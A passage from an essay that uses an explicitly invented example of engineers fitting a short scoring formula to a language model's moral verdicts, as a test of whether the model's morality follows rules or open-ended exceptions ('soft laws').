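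The last result is a small step towards testing Horgan and Timmons's view, but it concerns morality as a whole rather than any one principle. A closer test would remove only the information that keeping promises matters, then check whether verdicts on theft stay the same. If researchers couldn't find that information, it might still be there, spread over weights that also have other functions.

### If a short rule predicts 900 verdicts out of 1,000

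Imagine that engineers collect a language model's verdicts on 1,000 moral cases and look for a short formula that predicts them. The example and all its numbers are invented. Their formula gives each case a score, using about a dozen terms like these:

score = 3 (if the action saves a life) − 2 (if it breaks a promise) − 1 (if it deceives someone)

The formula classifies an action as wrong if its score is below zero. Breaking a promise scores −2, so it counts as wrong, but breaking a promise to save a life scores 1, so it doesn't. The formula matches the model's classification in 900 cases. That is impressive only if simpler formulas do much worse. If the model classified 850 of the cases as wrong, a formula that classified every case as wrong would match it in those 850.

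The other 100 verdicts could be noise. To find out, the engineers can repeat each case 60 times with different wording, as Sauter and Schirmer did, and change trivial details such as the weather. If the model outputs "wrong" 33 times and "not wrong" 27 times, no rule about the content of the case could reliably predict a single answer.

Or the formula may lack a principle. Suppose many of the 100 cases involve someone who breaks a promise after the other person has released her from it. Giving release a score of +2 would fix these cases, but it would also wrongly excuse, for example, a woman who deceives her friend after he releases her from an unrelated promise, which she keeps anyway. The engineers need a term that adds 2 only when someone has been released from a promise and breaks it. If this term corrects many of the failures, and does the same in new cases, it was the missing principle.

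The remaining possibility is that the exceptions are open-ended. In one case the promise was a joke, in another the person it was made to has died, and in another keeping it would humiliate his daughter. Each new condition corrects one or two verdicts, but new cases bring exceptions that no existing condition covers.

| Why the formula fails | Repeat the case with trivial changes | Add a condition to the formula | Try 1,000 new cases |
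|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | The verdict varies | No condition reliably helps | About as many failures, with no pattern |
| A missing principle | The verdict stays the same | One condition corrects many verdicts | The condition still works, and few failures remain |
| Open-ended exceptions | The verdict stays the same | Each condition corrects one or two verdicts | New failures that the added conditions don't cover |

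A defender of soft laws predicts the result in the last row, and a classicist should expect the one in the row above it. The real result might be a mixture. Perhaps 40 of the failures are noise and the condition about release explains 35 more. The engineers then need 20 separate conditions to correct the last 25, and in 1,000 new cases those conditions correct only 3 of another 25 failures. Engineers running the general test for softness would look for this pattern. To complete the test, they would also have to show that removing the model's representation of, say, the daughter's humiliation restores the usual verdict.

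How well a formula matches the verdicts depends partly on which cases are chosen. If the engineers generate the cases from a template with a dozen features, nothing else can matter, so a short formula may match nearly all the verdicts. Guarini's network could have no endless list of exceptions for the same reason. If the engineers collect only bizarre cases, almost any formula will do badly. A fair set would come from real life and be collected by people who don't know the formula.

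Even a long run of new exceptions wouldn't prove that no rule exists. The engineers described the cases in terms of promises, lies and lives, which may be the wrong terms. Researchers similarly missed the rule for modular multiplication until they reordered the numbers. One principle about what people can reasonably expect of each other might cover the joke, the death and the humiliated daughter. The exceptions would be good evidence against the formulas the engineers had tried, but weaker evidence against those nobody had thought of.

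Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the formula governs the model's verdicts, because the formula could fit all 1,000 without playing any part in how the model reaches them. The rule about the forecast fits Ben's umbrella habits in the same way.
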